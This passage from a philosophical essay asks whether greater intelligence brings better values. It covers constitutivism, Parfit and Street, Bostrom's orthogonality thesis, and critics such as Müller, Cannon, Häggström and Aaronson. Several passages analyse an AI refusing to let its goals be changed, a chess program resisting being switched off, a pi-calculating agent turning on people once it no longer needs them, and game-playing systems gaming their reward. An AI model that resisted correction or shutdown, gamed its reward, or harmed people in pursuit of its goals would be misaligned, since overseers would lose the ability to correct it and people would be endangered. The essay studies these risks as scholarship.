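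Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, finds two similar problems in theories of this kind. They cannot derive definite norms from agency alone, and they start from an individual, which makes it hard to explain why morality is social. He proposes treating agency as social from the start. This would help with the sixth step for creatures who become agents by living among others, but a mind that developed alone might not be an agent in his sense.

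Korsgaard does not expect all reflective minds to agree about everything. She thinks alien scientists would share our most general ideas of "right" and "good", because they too must have asked what they ought to believe and do. But their answers might differ from ours, since they could face different problems.

### Why be an agent?

Philosophers call views like Korsgaard's constitutivism because they derive norms from what constitutes agency, or makes something an agent. *Agency, shmagency* (Enoch, 2006) raises an objection that applies even if every step of her argument is sound. The usual illustration is chess. Someone who moves a rook diagonally breaks a rule that makes the game chess, but this is a criticism only if he has a reason to play chess rather than another game with the same pieces.

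Enoch imagines a "shmagent" that does something very like acting but lacks the aims that supposedly define agency. If we tell the shmagent that every agent must value humanity, it can ask why it should be an agent. We can't answer by appealing to the norms of agency, because that assumes the shmagent has a reason to be an agent. In *Shmagency Revisited*, Enoch says that such norms may be as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have, unless we have an independent reason to be agents.

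Some constitutivists reply that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. A chess player can stop playing and consider whether to start again, but anyone who considers whether to be an agent is already acting as one. Yet being unable to leave an activity does not give anyone a reason to follow its rules, just as a conscript who can't leave the army may still see no reason to fight well.

Matthew Silverstein's *The Shmagency Question* (2015) gives a better reply, arguing that asking what reasons one has makes sense only from an agent's point of view. If so, the shmagent has no further question about reasons to ask. This reply doesn't depend on the claim that agency has authority because it is inescapable.

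This may answer the shmagent's demand for a reason, but it doesn't establish how a superior mind would behave. A shmagent might lose the argument, or never take part in it, and go on as before. If anything that pursues goals intelligently is an agent, then every superior mind is an agent, but it is hard to see why it must value humanity. If agency requires more than this, it may be easier to show that agents must value humanity, but a superior mind might not be an agent.

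### Smith on what coherent minds would want

In defending internalism, Michael Smith made right action depend on what we would want if we were fully rational. He also tried to show that fully rational people would want the same things. In *The Moral Problem* he supported this by observing that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Sometimes it does, as it did over slavery, but the people arguing were all human, so their agreement could come from shared feelings. It is therefore weak evidence about minds that lack those feelings.

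In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith sketches an argument that doesn't rely on human agreement. He takes a rational mind to have the capacities to believe things for good reasons and to satisfy its desires. These two capacities can conflict. For example, a shopkeeper who badly wants to believe his business is sound may satisfy this desire by never opening the accounts.

Smith argues that a mind can keep both capacities fully working only if it desires certain things for their own sake. Above other things, it must want not to interfere with anyone's use of these capacities, now or in the future, and to do what it can to ensure that it and others have them. He thinks that agony always prevents people from using these capacities properly, so a fully coherent mind would also want to avoid agony. If he is right, at least some good ends come from coherence alone, and Hume was wrong to think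 that no ends are more rational than others.

The difficulty is the word "anyone". A desire to protect his own thinking would cure the shopkeeper's self-deception, which damages that thinking. But it would give him no reason to stop deceiving his customers, which does his thinking no harm and may require him to think very clearly. Smith could answer that the shopkeeper already relies on his future self to reason well, and that protecting only that self would be arbitrary. But he relies on his future self to carry out his plans, and he doesn't rely on most strangers for anything. A superior mind would probably rely on other minds even less.

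The desires Smith describes also fall short of benevolence. They would protect people's ability to think and act, which is a large part of what we want others to respect. But a widow who reasons perfectly well may still be lonely, and these desires would give a coherent mind no reason to visit her.

### The coherent Caligula

In *Morality as consistency in living*, a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures, Gibbard (1999) introduced an imaginary Caligula who has become the standard test for such theories. This Caligula, based on the Roman emperor with a reputation for cruelty, wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the facts, he reasons without mistakes, and his desires fit together perfectly.

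Korsgaard has to say that Caligula can't value his goal without valuing humanity, including his victims' humanity. Caligula could reply that he values himself as a tormentor, and that he understands what his victims say as well as the interrogator does. Smith has to show that Caligula is incoherent. Torture destroys the victims' capacities, but it leaves Caligula's intact, and he needs accurate beliefs about his victims to hurt them. He is incoherent only if a coherent mind must protect other minds, and that claim is the part of Smith's argument that most needs support.

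Perhaps no fully rational person with Caligula's desires has ever lived. Cruel people are often frightened or confused, and might be less cruel if they were neither. This supports the claim that learning usually improves conduct, but it doesn't show that a fully rational mind couldn't have Caligula's desires.

Sharon Street accepts that a fully rational Caligula who wants to torture people is possible, and that he makes no mistake about his reasons. She holds that a person's values depend on that person's attitudes, so she can't say that he has overlooked a truth about suffering. According to a reader's comment on the blog exapologist (2013), part of her defence is to separate moral reasons from a person's reasons overall. Torture could then be immoral even though Caligula had no overall reason to stop. We could condemn him and lock him up, but we couldn't expect to change his mind by argument.

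Street also uses such characters against moral realists. Her other examples include a man devoted to counting blades of grass. Each is as coherent as we are, yet a realist must say that each is blind to the truth about values. Street compares our chance of having the right values to a lottery, because at most a few of the coherent sets of values a mind could have would match an independent truth. If there is such a truth, we have probably missed it too.

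Richard Chappell replies in *Moral Lottery* (2011) that in a real lottery we know every ticket has the same chance, whereas we have no reason to think every possible set of values is equally likely to be true. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, since a realist may reasonably think it far more likely that agony is bad than that counting grass is the only thing worth doing. But she makes that estimate using the values she already has, and Caligula could use his to reach the opposite estimate. Chappell's reply therefore lets realists stay confident in their values without giving Caligula a reason to doubt his own.

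### Pain on future Tuesdays

Caligula's desires are about other people, but Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man with a strange attitude to his own pain. He cares equally about all his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday, which don't concern him at all. So he would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday, even though he minds pain as much as anyone else does when Tuesday comes. He knows which operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar.

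Parfit thinks the man is irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains and has no reason to. Parfit does not think that an unusual preference is irrational in itself. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and he thinks neither group is irrational. He even calls a desire for parsley on the moon, an example from Thomas Nagel, "an excellent whim".

Parfit objects to concerns that draw an arbitrary line. One imaginary man cares half as much about anything that happens more than a year from now. He would accept three weeks of pain in thirteen months to avoid two weeks of pain in eleven months, because he counts the later pain as only a week and a half. Another is very generous to people who live within a mile of his home and cares little about anyone further away. Parfit thinks these men are irrational too, because suffering just outside a line is no different from suffering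 just inside it.

Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), which Chappell summarises and answers in an earlier post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street says that if the man's attitude changes at midnight, as in Parfit's version, he is at war with himself. He arranges the operation on Monday and tries to escape it on Tuesday. We may think something has gone wrong because of this conflict, as if he were mistreating another person, and not because his preference is irrational.

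She therefore imagines a more consistent man, whom she calls Indy. He remains indifferent to pain when Tuesday comes, feeling it with the detachment of a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so his choice of a Tuesday operation begins to look sensible. This fits Korsgaard's view that pain is painful partly because we have an urge to fight the sensation, which is why lying down can help even when the sensation stays the same.

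Chappell objects that this changes the example. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he no longer minded pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. He really cares about how the pain feels to him, and it feels different on Tuesdays.

Chappell tests whether Indy is really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays by offering him a choice between two treatments by a machine that produces experiences. One would make him suffer intensely on Tuesday while believing that it is Wednesday, so that his detachment doesn't protect him. The other would make him suffer moderately on Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks Tuesday, Chappell thinks he seems as irrational as Parfit's man did.

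Chappell is right that Indy seemed reasonable only because he didn't really suffer. Nearly everyone would think it insane to pick the worse suffering because of the day of the week. But the test doesn't reveal any false belief or contradiction in someone who does, so Street can admit that the choice is bizarre and still deny that it is a mistake.

### The premise that divides them

Parfit and Street can agree about all the beliefs and desires of a man who ignores his future agony on Tuesdays. They disagree about whether the nature of a thing can give everyone a reason to want it or avoid it, whatever they already want. Parfit believes that it can. On his view, what agony is like gives everyone a reason to avoid it, so the man is failing to respond to a reason. Street believes the man has a reason to avoid the agony only if something he already values gives him one.

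In passages that Smith quotes from *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit distinguishes two sorts of rationality. People are procedurally rational if they deliberate well, by fully imagining the effects of their choices, judging probabilities correctly and avoiding wishful thinking. To be substantively rational, they must also have the desires that they have decisive reasons to have. Parfit thinks procedural rationality requires no particular desires, except perhaps a few without which people could not act at all. So he and Street largely agree that good deliberation does not determine what people want. Smith disagrees with both, because he thinks a coherent mind must have certain desires even if nothing outside the mind gives it a reason to have them.

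If "fully rational" means substantively rational, all fully rational minds want to avoid agony, but only because we wouldn't call a mind fully rational if it didn't. Clarke's word "uncorrupted" raised the same difficulty. We could not tell from a superior mind's skill in reasoning whether it was rational in this sense, because even if Parfit is right that there are reasons to want to avoid agony, a mind might reason very well and still not respond to them.

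Parfit's argument about Tuesdays does not establish benevolence either. In *Reasons and Persons* he says that having no concern for others is deplorable but "may not be irrational". The man who helps only people within a mile is irrational because he cares about suffering but ignores some of it for no good reason. Parfit's objection would not apply to a man who never cared about anyone else's suffering, because he would not be making that kind of arbitrary distinction. Caligula is harder to classify, because Parfit also says that it is irrational to want something worth avoiding. To show that Caligula is irrational, Parfit would have to establish that other people's suffering is worth avoiding for Caligula, and not only for them.

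## The claim that any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal

A man who does not care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays may be irrational, as Parfit thought, and still be extremely intelligent. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, takes no side on whether the man is irrational. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The man could plan an operation, and everything else in his life, without making a mistake in any of these.

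Bostrom calls his main claim the orthogonality thesis because he treats intelligence and final goals as orthogonal, like the axes of a graph that meet at right angles. He holds that, with a few exceptions, every point on the graph represents a possible agent. A superintelligence, his term for an artificial agent far more intelligent than any human being, could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on an island, calculating the digits of pi, or making as many paperclips as possible. He reasons that a search for the best plan can serve any goal.

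Bostrom thinks people find this hard to believe because the only highly intelligent minds they know are human. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

### A narrower claim than Hume's

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defends the thesis at length in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He compares it with Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but calls it narrower because "intelligence" and "final goals" carry less evaluative meaning than "reason" and "morality". Hume denied that reason of any kind could give us our ends, while Bostrom and Armstrong deny only that skill in reaching ends determines which ends an agent has. Someone who thinks that reason includes seeing what is worth wanting can therefore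 reject Hume's claim and accept theirs.

Clarke could have accepted this claim for every finite mind, because his proof concerns only a mind that knows every truth and needs nothing. The claim is harder to reconcile with Price's view that goodness rises with knowledge in every mind.

Hume also thought that no belief moves anyone without a desire. Bostrom says this would support the thesis, because no discovery could then force an agent to change its goals. But he thinks the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong, for any of three reasons:

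- The agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever motive a belief brings.
- High intelligence might not bring the beliefs that motivate.
- An artificial system might be so unlike us that nothing in it corresponds to our beliefs and desires.

The first reason alone answers most internalists, since an agent could be somewhat inclined to keep a promise and still break it because it wanted paperclips more.

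Price would dispute Bostrom's suggestion that an agent might have perfect instrumental rationality and still lack a faculty it would need to grasp moral facts. Price held that we perceive rightness with the same power that gives us the ideas of number, equality and cause, so an agent without it couldn't plan anything. But he didn't show that an agent must have this power either fully or not at all. Someone who readily sees that a proof is valid can still be slow to notice that a remark was cruel.

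### Why such agents seem possible

Armstrong admits that the thesis "taken literally, is false", because some goals conflict with being intelligent. An agent that wanted above all to be much less efficient would not stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. The same is true of an agent that wanted to impress people who wanted it to be less efficient.

His third example uses Kurt Gödel's result that any consistent system of proof rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. An agent might want to prove the statement that a more intelligent version of itself could not prove. If it became that version, it could never prove it.

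Armstrong also excludes goals that are too complicated to use. An agent could not function if describing its goal took five planets' worth of material, or if it needed twenty years each time it checked what the goal was. With these exceptions, he claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. The exceptions do little to support the rationalists' position, since none of them rules out cruelty or indifference.

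Armstrong then argues that such agents are possible. His first argument begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines a being with similar powers that has some strange goal and tries to design an ordinary machine to achieve it. If the being could succeed, a machine with that goal can exist, even though its designer can't.

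The next argument does not depend on impossible beings. Suppose someone credibly threatened to destroy a rich society unless it made as many paperclips as it could. The society would probably become very good at making them. Anyone who thinks intelligence cannot serve this goal has to explain why the society would fail.

One could object that the society's final goal is to survive, and that making paperclips is only a means to it. Armstrong answers by building the threat into the agent. One part of the system does the thinking, and another measures progress towards the goal and punishes the first for falling short. Perhaps no mind in this system values paperclips for their own sake, but that would make little difference to anyone harmed by its efforts to make them.

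Armstrong's argument from oracles is harder to answer. He defines an oracle as a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. An agent of ordinary intelligence with a bad goal could ask an oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the one that best serves its goal. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with a bad goal, so anyone who denies that such a thing is possible must also deny that oracles are possible. Price might well deny that oracles are possible, since he thought that a mind with enough understanding would love what is right, and such a mind would not tell a poisoner which dose to use. But he would then have to hold that nothing could predict the effects of a poison extremely well without caring about the victim.

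Armstrong finds it still less plausible that all superintelligences would end up with the same few goals. For that to happen, designers with unusual goals would have to try to prevent it and fail, even if they saw it coming. In *General purpose intelligence*, a version of the paper that he posted on a forum, he says he will have succeeded if people who expect a clever machine to discover the right morality have to argue for that view.

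### Possible, easy and likely

None of these arguments establishes what a superintelligence would probably want. Even if every combination on Bostrom's graph is possible, the goals that minds actually have may depend on how those minds came about. Similarly, a pack of cards can be in any order, but a new pack is usually sorted by suit because the factory packs it that way.

Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. Elsewhere in the paper, he says he thinks it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one that cares about human welfare. This prediction about engineering may be true, but it doesn't follow from the thesis. Armstrong expects the builders of the first such agents to aim at a small range of goals,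 and he says the thesis is mainly a warning to them that high intelligence will not guarantee good goals.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis cautiously, saying that training a system to be very good at reasoning about means and ends "doesn't guarantee" that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or the objective moral good. This version contradicts the claim that intelligence must bring goodness, but not the claim that it usually does.

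The difference matters because Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference. An agent whose final goal was to calculate pi might cooperate with people while it needed them, and destroy them if it expected to calculate more digits that way. If such agents are merely possible, we can try not to build one, but if they are the usual result of making a mind very intelligent, we might build one despite good intentions.

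### Why an agent would usually keep its goal

Someone might hope that a superintelligence with a foolish goal would think about it and choose a better one. Suppose an agent's only final goal is to calculate digits of pi. It can rewrite its own goals, and a visitor suggests that it should care about planting gardens instead. It predicts these results for the coming year:

| Choice | Digits of pi calculated | Gardens planted |
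|---|---|---|
| Keep its goal | 1,000 billion | 0 |
| Change its goal | 50 billion | 400 |

The agent has not yet changed, so only the digits matter to it. It refuses to change because keeping its goal would produce 950 billion more digits. The 400 gardens do not affect this decision, although they would be all that mattered to the agent after the change.

If the agent had started with gardens as its goal, it would have refused to change to pi, because keeping its goal would produce 400 gardens and changing it would produce none. Its refusal to give up pi is therefore not evidence that pi is the better goal. A benevolent agent would protect its benevolence for the same reason.

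Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, uses it to explain why a superintelligence might be able to reconsider its goals but have no motive to change them. In a summary of the paper, Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. If he changed this goal, he might join the other side, so he has a reason to keep it.

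There are exceptions. Suppose the visitor offers to calculate 2,000 billion digits if the agent changes its goal. Changing would then produce 2,050 billion digits, so the agent accepts. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a more violent case, in which an agent that makes paperclips falls into the power of a stronger one that wants to preserve ecosystems. The stronger agent threatens to destroy the weaker one, and then every paperclip it finds, unless the weaker agent adopts its goal. If the weaker agent complies, the stronger one promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The paperclip maker works out that complying would lead to more paperclips, so it adopts the new goal.

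Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent might change its own goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its word so that others will bargain with it, or drop part of a goal that takes too many resources to store. Or it might already have the final goal of becoming compassionate. In each case, the agent judges the change by the goals it has before making it.

The calculation depends on that assumption, which Price would reject. He thought a mind could see that one end was better than another, whatever it wanted at the time. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a superintelligence could not do this, Häggström answered that the goal of such a machine would always have been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal which no discovery would change.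 Price and Bostrom disagree about whether that is possible.

Human beings seem to change their final goals fairly often. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child although they don't much like children, expecting to love the child for its own sake. Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This makes us look more like the agent in the table, but it leaves out much of what people care about. A hunger striker still wants food but cares more about something else, perhaps a cause he first heard of a year ago.

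### Two senses of "intelligence"

Writers who fear superintelligence often use the thesis as a premise. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the argument as follows:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligence, and they would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

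Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it must mean general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities at a higher level, and in the second it must mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal. People can reflect on their goals on ethical grounds and revise them, so an agent with every human ability could do so too. Müller and Cannon see no reason to expect that such an agent would keep a goal like making paperclips.

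Müller and Cannon argue that purely instrumental intelligence would not be dangerous enough. A chess program deals only with the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to realise things about the world beyond it, such as that it cannot win if someone switches it off. But if it can discover that robbing a bank would help it win, because it could use the money to pay its opponent to lose, they argue that it should also be able to discover that some things are more important than winning. Any line between the two kinds of thought seems arbitrary to them.

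The line between reasoning about means and reasoning about goals seems less arbitrary when we ask why the agent has each thought. A burglar planning a break-in considers the alarm, the neighbours' dog, the police patrols and even next month's price of silver, because each affects what he will gain. He could also ask whether he should burgle at all, but his planning doesn't require him to. Müller and Cannon are right that general intelligence includes the ability to ask this question, but they have not shown that an agent would ask it, or what standard it would use to answer it.

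Häggström considers four possibilities they raise. A superintelligence might be unable to reflect on its goals, might be able to reflect but not do so, might reflect but never revise its goals, or might revise them but not act on the new ones. He rejects the first because a superintelligence has every ability we have, and the last because an agent's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. He thinks a superintelligence would sometimes reflect on its goals but rarely revise them, for the reason the pi example illustrates.

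Müller and Cannon can point out that human beings do all of these things. Häggström replies that people change their goals easily because they don't clearly know what they want. That explains a student who keeps changing careers, but not a woman who has planned her revenge for years, knows exactly what she wants, and gives it up after thinking about what it would do to her enemy's children. However, she may have given it up because of other things she cares about. If so, her decision doesn't show that reflection could change a mind that cared about only one thing.

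Häggström also considers the thought that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. He says that for an agent whose only goal is to win at the board game Go, "better" means "winning more games", so the thought is false, and a highly intelligent agent would avoid believing it. This is an unconvincing account of what people mean by "better", since an agent that understood them would know they aren't talking about Go. His stronger reply is that the agent could agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, and still not care.

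The two senses of intelligence also matter for *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), which relies on the thesis to argue that wisdom is more than intelligence with better data and more computing power. On this view, intelligence is used to pursue a goal, and wisdom to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. If intelligence means instrumental rationality, this is true by definition. Müller and Cannon could answer that general intelligence already includes much of what the paper calls wisdom.

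### Learning facts and learning morals

The American philosopher Peter Railton gives a reason to think that a mind might not develop instrumental rationality in isolation. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he considers whether artificial systems could be sensitive to ethical concerns, meaning that they could reliably notice the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. As Dung explains, Railton suggests that learning moral values and learning about the rest of the world may depend on each other. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If Railton is right, it would be hard to remove an intelligent system's moral responsiveness without damaging its other abilities.

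Railton suggests that morality might come with intelligence by default. This doesn't contradict Bostrom's thesis, because Railton does not say that every possible superintelligence would be moral. Even if most of the intelligent minds anyone built were moral, almost any other combination of intelligence and goals would still be possible.

Dung replies that moral understanding is different from moral motivation. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what people ought to do without caring about any of it. This is a good answer if moral learning consists only of learning which acts are right. But Railton's description includes responding appropriately as well as noticing. A child who learns to play with others usually learns that hitting hurts and becomes less willing to hit, and these may not be separate lessons. If general intelligence depended on this kind of learning,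 motivation would come with it, and Dung's distinction would not remove the difficulty.

That condition is still very uncertain. Psychopaths' deficits may share a cause in how human brains develop, and a different kind of mind might lack that cause. An agent can also choose not to use its ability to respond appropriately. A confidence trickster, for example, knows when someone needs comforting and can comfort her well, but he does so only when he profits from it.

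Dung offers some evidence that goals and ability can vary separately. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, a system learns to get as much reward as possible. Its designers can choose almost any rule for what earns reward, as long as the rewards don't come too rarely. Some systems that learned to play video games pursued a pointless goal very competently, collecting points by moving endlessly in circles instead of playing the game as its makers intended. Dung admits that it is an open question whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of real problems from just any reward. Railton's suggestion gives some reason to doubt that it could.

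### If moral truths exist and move whoever knows them

Häggström, who is sceptical about moral realism, sets out what would have to be true for a superintelligence to be moral. He had already named moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in Bostrom's account, in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). In 2021 he listed three conditions:

1. There are objective moral truths.
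2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
3. Any such agent that knows them must act on them.

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The first two conditions correspond to Clarke's premises 1 and 2, extended from God to every very intelligent mind. The third is stronger than ordinary internalism, which implies only a motive. It is stronger even than premise 3, because it lacks Clarke's exception for corrupted wills.

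Dung discusses a version that needs only a motive, and uses the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers to show that this version's premises are fairly popular. Among metaethicists, who study the nature of moral judgement, 65.35% accept or lean towards moral realism and 41.18% accept or lean towards internalism. The survey did not cover moral scepticism, the view that moral truths are unknowable, but Dung says it has few defenders.

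These figures don't show how many metaethicists hold both views. If the same people answered both questions, the share could be anywhere from 6.53% (65.35 + 41.18 − 100) to 41.18%, which would mean that every internalist is a realist. The lower limit is easier to see in round numbers. If 65 of 100 metaethicists are realists and 41 are internalists, only 35 are not realists, so at least 6 of the 41 internalists must be realists.

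If realists were as likely as everyone else to be internalists, the share of respondents who accept both views would be the product of the two figures, 26.9%. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would put the share below that. Many internalists also accept only a conditional form of the view, and a superintelligence might not meet the condition. The survey therefore shows respectable support for each premise, but it doesn't show that many philosophers accept the whole argument.

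In his main reply, Dung grants internalism in its strongest, unconditional form. Internalists say that an amoralist doesn't make genuine moral judgements, and they would say the same of a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Such an agent is still possible under their theory, even if what it does can't be called "moral judgement", and Dung remarks that this "is not comforting".

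Dung is right that internalism by itself works like the rule of a rowing club that admits only people who can swim. Every member can swim, but joining teaches nobody to swim, and a champion rower who can't swim is not a member.

But the argument Dung is answering has other premises. The first two conditions are supposed to show that a superintelligence would make moral judgments, because an agent that knows killing is wrong must judge that it is wrong. If a superintelligence is certain to know the moral truths, and strong internalism is true, it must have some motive to act on them. Dung therefore can't rely only on what internalism means. He also has to deny that great intelligence guarantees moral knowledge.

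A defender of this claim can reasonably deny that an agent that is intelligent in Bostrom's sense must make genuine moral judgements. The agent could answer every moral question correctly, predict what people would condemn, and use these abilities to get more paperclips. If genuine moral judgement requires something more, the agent's abilities don't ensure that it makes such judgements. Even if moral truths are knowable, a clever agent might not know them.

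Dung would then have to say that the superintelligence is ignorant of some truths but that its ignorance doesn't spoil its planning. This answer works against the claim that a superintelligence must be moral, but not against Clarke's older claim about God, whose infinite mind knows every truth by definition. If there are moral truths and strong internalism is correct, that mind must have some motive to do right, and Clarke would need only premise 4 to show that nothing outweighs that motive.

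Even if all three of Häggström's conditions were met, we might not benefit. He cites a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the true morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence acting on this morality would turn all the matter it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the most efficient arrangement for this. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests reserving our galaxy for people and using about a hundred billion others to produce pleasure. Balguy had already supposed that a perfectly good being might have aims that limit our happiness.

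### A tendency towards goodness

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but thinks such a system would be hard to produce. In his 2023 blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he rejects the version of the orthogonality thesis that matters in practice and proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead. He believes the angle between intelligence and goals is large but smaller than a right angle, so the two still point partly in the same direction. He says some brilliant people care mostly about heroin, but something usually had to separate their intelligence from their goals.

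He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, and he credits it with the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He says that anyone who accepts the practical version of the thesis can't regard knowledge as a means of moral improvement. This is too strong, because education works on human beings, nearly all of whom already have some sympathy that it can widen. Someone could believe that education makes people better without expecting it to do the same for a mind that began with no sympathy.

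Aaronson also calls the Second World War an enormous test of the thesis. He says the more moral side won partly because it attracted the more thoughtful scientists. But the winning side included Stalin, and many of those scientists were refugees whom the Nazis had driven out for being Jewish.

Aaronson is more persuasive when he questions whether a powerful AI would have a single fixed goal. One could say that ChatGPT's goal is to be helpful, to predict the next word, or both. If future systems have several goals, or goals that change, the argument from the pi calculator applies to them less directly, because they have no single standard for rejecting every change. By 2025 he was less confident. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about the book of that title, he says he doesn't know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice".

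The blogger Bentham's Bulldog relies more on moral realism. In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), he argues that a man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays would start to care if he were fully rational. He argues that a mind ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would likewise see that pleasure, unlike paperclips, is worth pursuing. He thinks an agent that can work out mathematical truths, which also aren't part of the physical world, should be able to work out moral truths too.

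Parfit's example supports this less than it seems to. Parfit thought that the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays reasons well but fails to respond to a reason, so better reasoning might not cure him. The comparison with mathematics is also imperfect. An agent with almost any goal has a motive to correct its mathematical mistakes, because they lead to failures such as bridges that fall down. To deal with people, it also needs to know what they think is right. But it could be mistaken about what is right, or never consider the question, and still achieve a goal such as making paperclips.

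Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, has a newer objection that does not depend on moral truth. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that the thesis doesn't apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they learn from human writing and so absorb human values along with human knowledge. He also argues that they need values in order to be intelligent. Any real situation contains far more possibilities than a computer could examine, which is known as the frame problem, and values direct attention to the ones that matter. Even someone buying a kettle can't list every consideration and give each one an exact weight. Heylighen concludes that an intelligence without such values would be unable to pick out the possibilities that matter.

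This is a serious objection to the picture of an agent with one simple goal and unlimited calculating power. A mind that copes with the real world probably needs many preferences about what to notice and what to ignore, but those preferences need not be kind. An experienced blackmailer, for example, is excellent at spotting what is relevant in a stranger's letters, and he learned this from the same society as everyone else. A system that absorbs human values from human writing also absorbs the cruel ones, and Heylighen himself says that the remaining task is to make sure these systems apply the ethical values they have learned.

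## Whether more knowledge goes with better conduct in people and AI systems

Price held that goodness rises with knowledge in every mind. If he was right, people who know more should generally behave better, and AI systems should behave better as they become more capable. Researchers have tested both predictions.

Testing cannot settle whether a perfect mind would be good, because every mind we can study is ignorant of something. Water shrinks as it cools to 4 degrees Celsius and then expands, so measurements taken only between 20 and 5 degrees would miss the reversal. Similarly, even if conduct steadily improves with knowledge among the minds we can study, the improvement might stop or reverse at levels of knowledge no one has observed.

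Evidence can count for or against the two weaker claims. The proportional claim is that whichever of two minds knows more is morally better, and the tendency claim is that learning usually improves conduct. What the evidence shows depends largely on how researchers define "knowing more". It could mean having thought harder about right and wrong, or only scoring higher on an intelligence test. People who know more in either sense may behave well simply because it benefits them.

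### Professors of ethics

If thinking about right and wrong improves conduct, people who do it for a living should behave better than their colleagues. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) looked for such a difference with a survey sent in early 2009 to 980 professors at universities in five American states. Of these, 573 (58 per cent) replied: 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors of other subjects. They rated various actions on a nine-point scale from very bad to very good, and then answered questions about their own conduct.

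| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Had eaten it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Thought it bad to have no organ-donor mark on one's driving licence | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Had the mark | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Thought it good to give a tenth of one's income to charity | 89% | 85% | 73% |
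| Typical share of income that donors gave in 2008 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |

The ethicists had stricter views but didn't behave noticeably better. Schwitzgebel and Rust gave each professor a point for each of seven kinds of conduct that most philosophers approved of, such as voting, giving blood and keeping in touch with one's mother. The averages were 4.4 for ethicists, 4.3 for other philosophers and 4.5 for professors in other fields.

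Most of these figures come from the professors' own reports and may be too favourable, but the researchers also tested some behaviour directly. They sent the professors up to three emails that seemed to come from students. About half of each group had claimed to answer every student's email. Of the 122 people who had made this claim and received all three messages, 31 per cent answered all three, though some said later that they had been thinking of students whose names they knew. Ethicists answered 1.9 of the three on average, the same as professors outside philosophy. The researchers also promised half the professors that they would give $10 to charity for a completed survey. This raised the response rate among other philosophers from 59 to 67 per cent, while ethicists responded at 59 per cent either way.

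The study measures moral reflection and moral opinion. It measures moral knowledge only if the ethicists' stricter opinions are also truer, and someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat would deny that they are. The email results avoid this problem because more than four-fifths of every group agreed that ignoring students is bad. Professors who agreed answered 63 per cent of the messages, compared with 61 per cent for the other professors.

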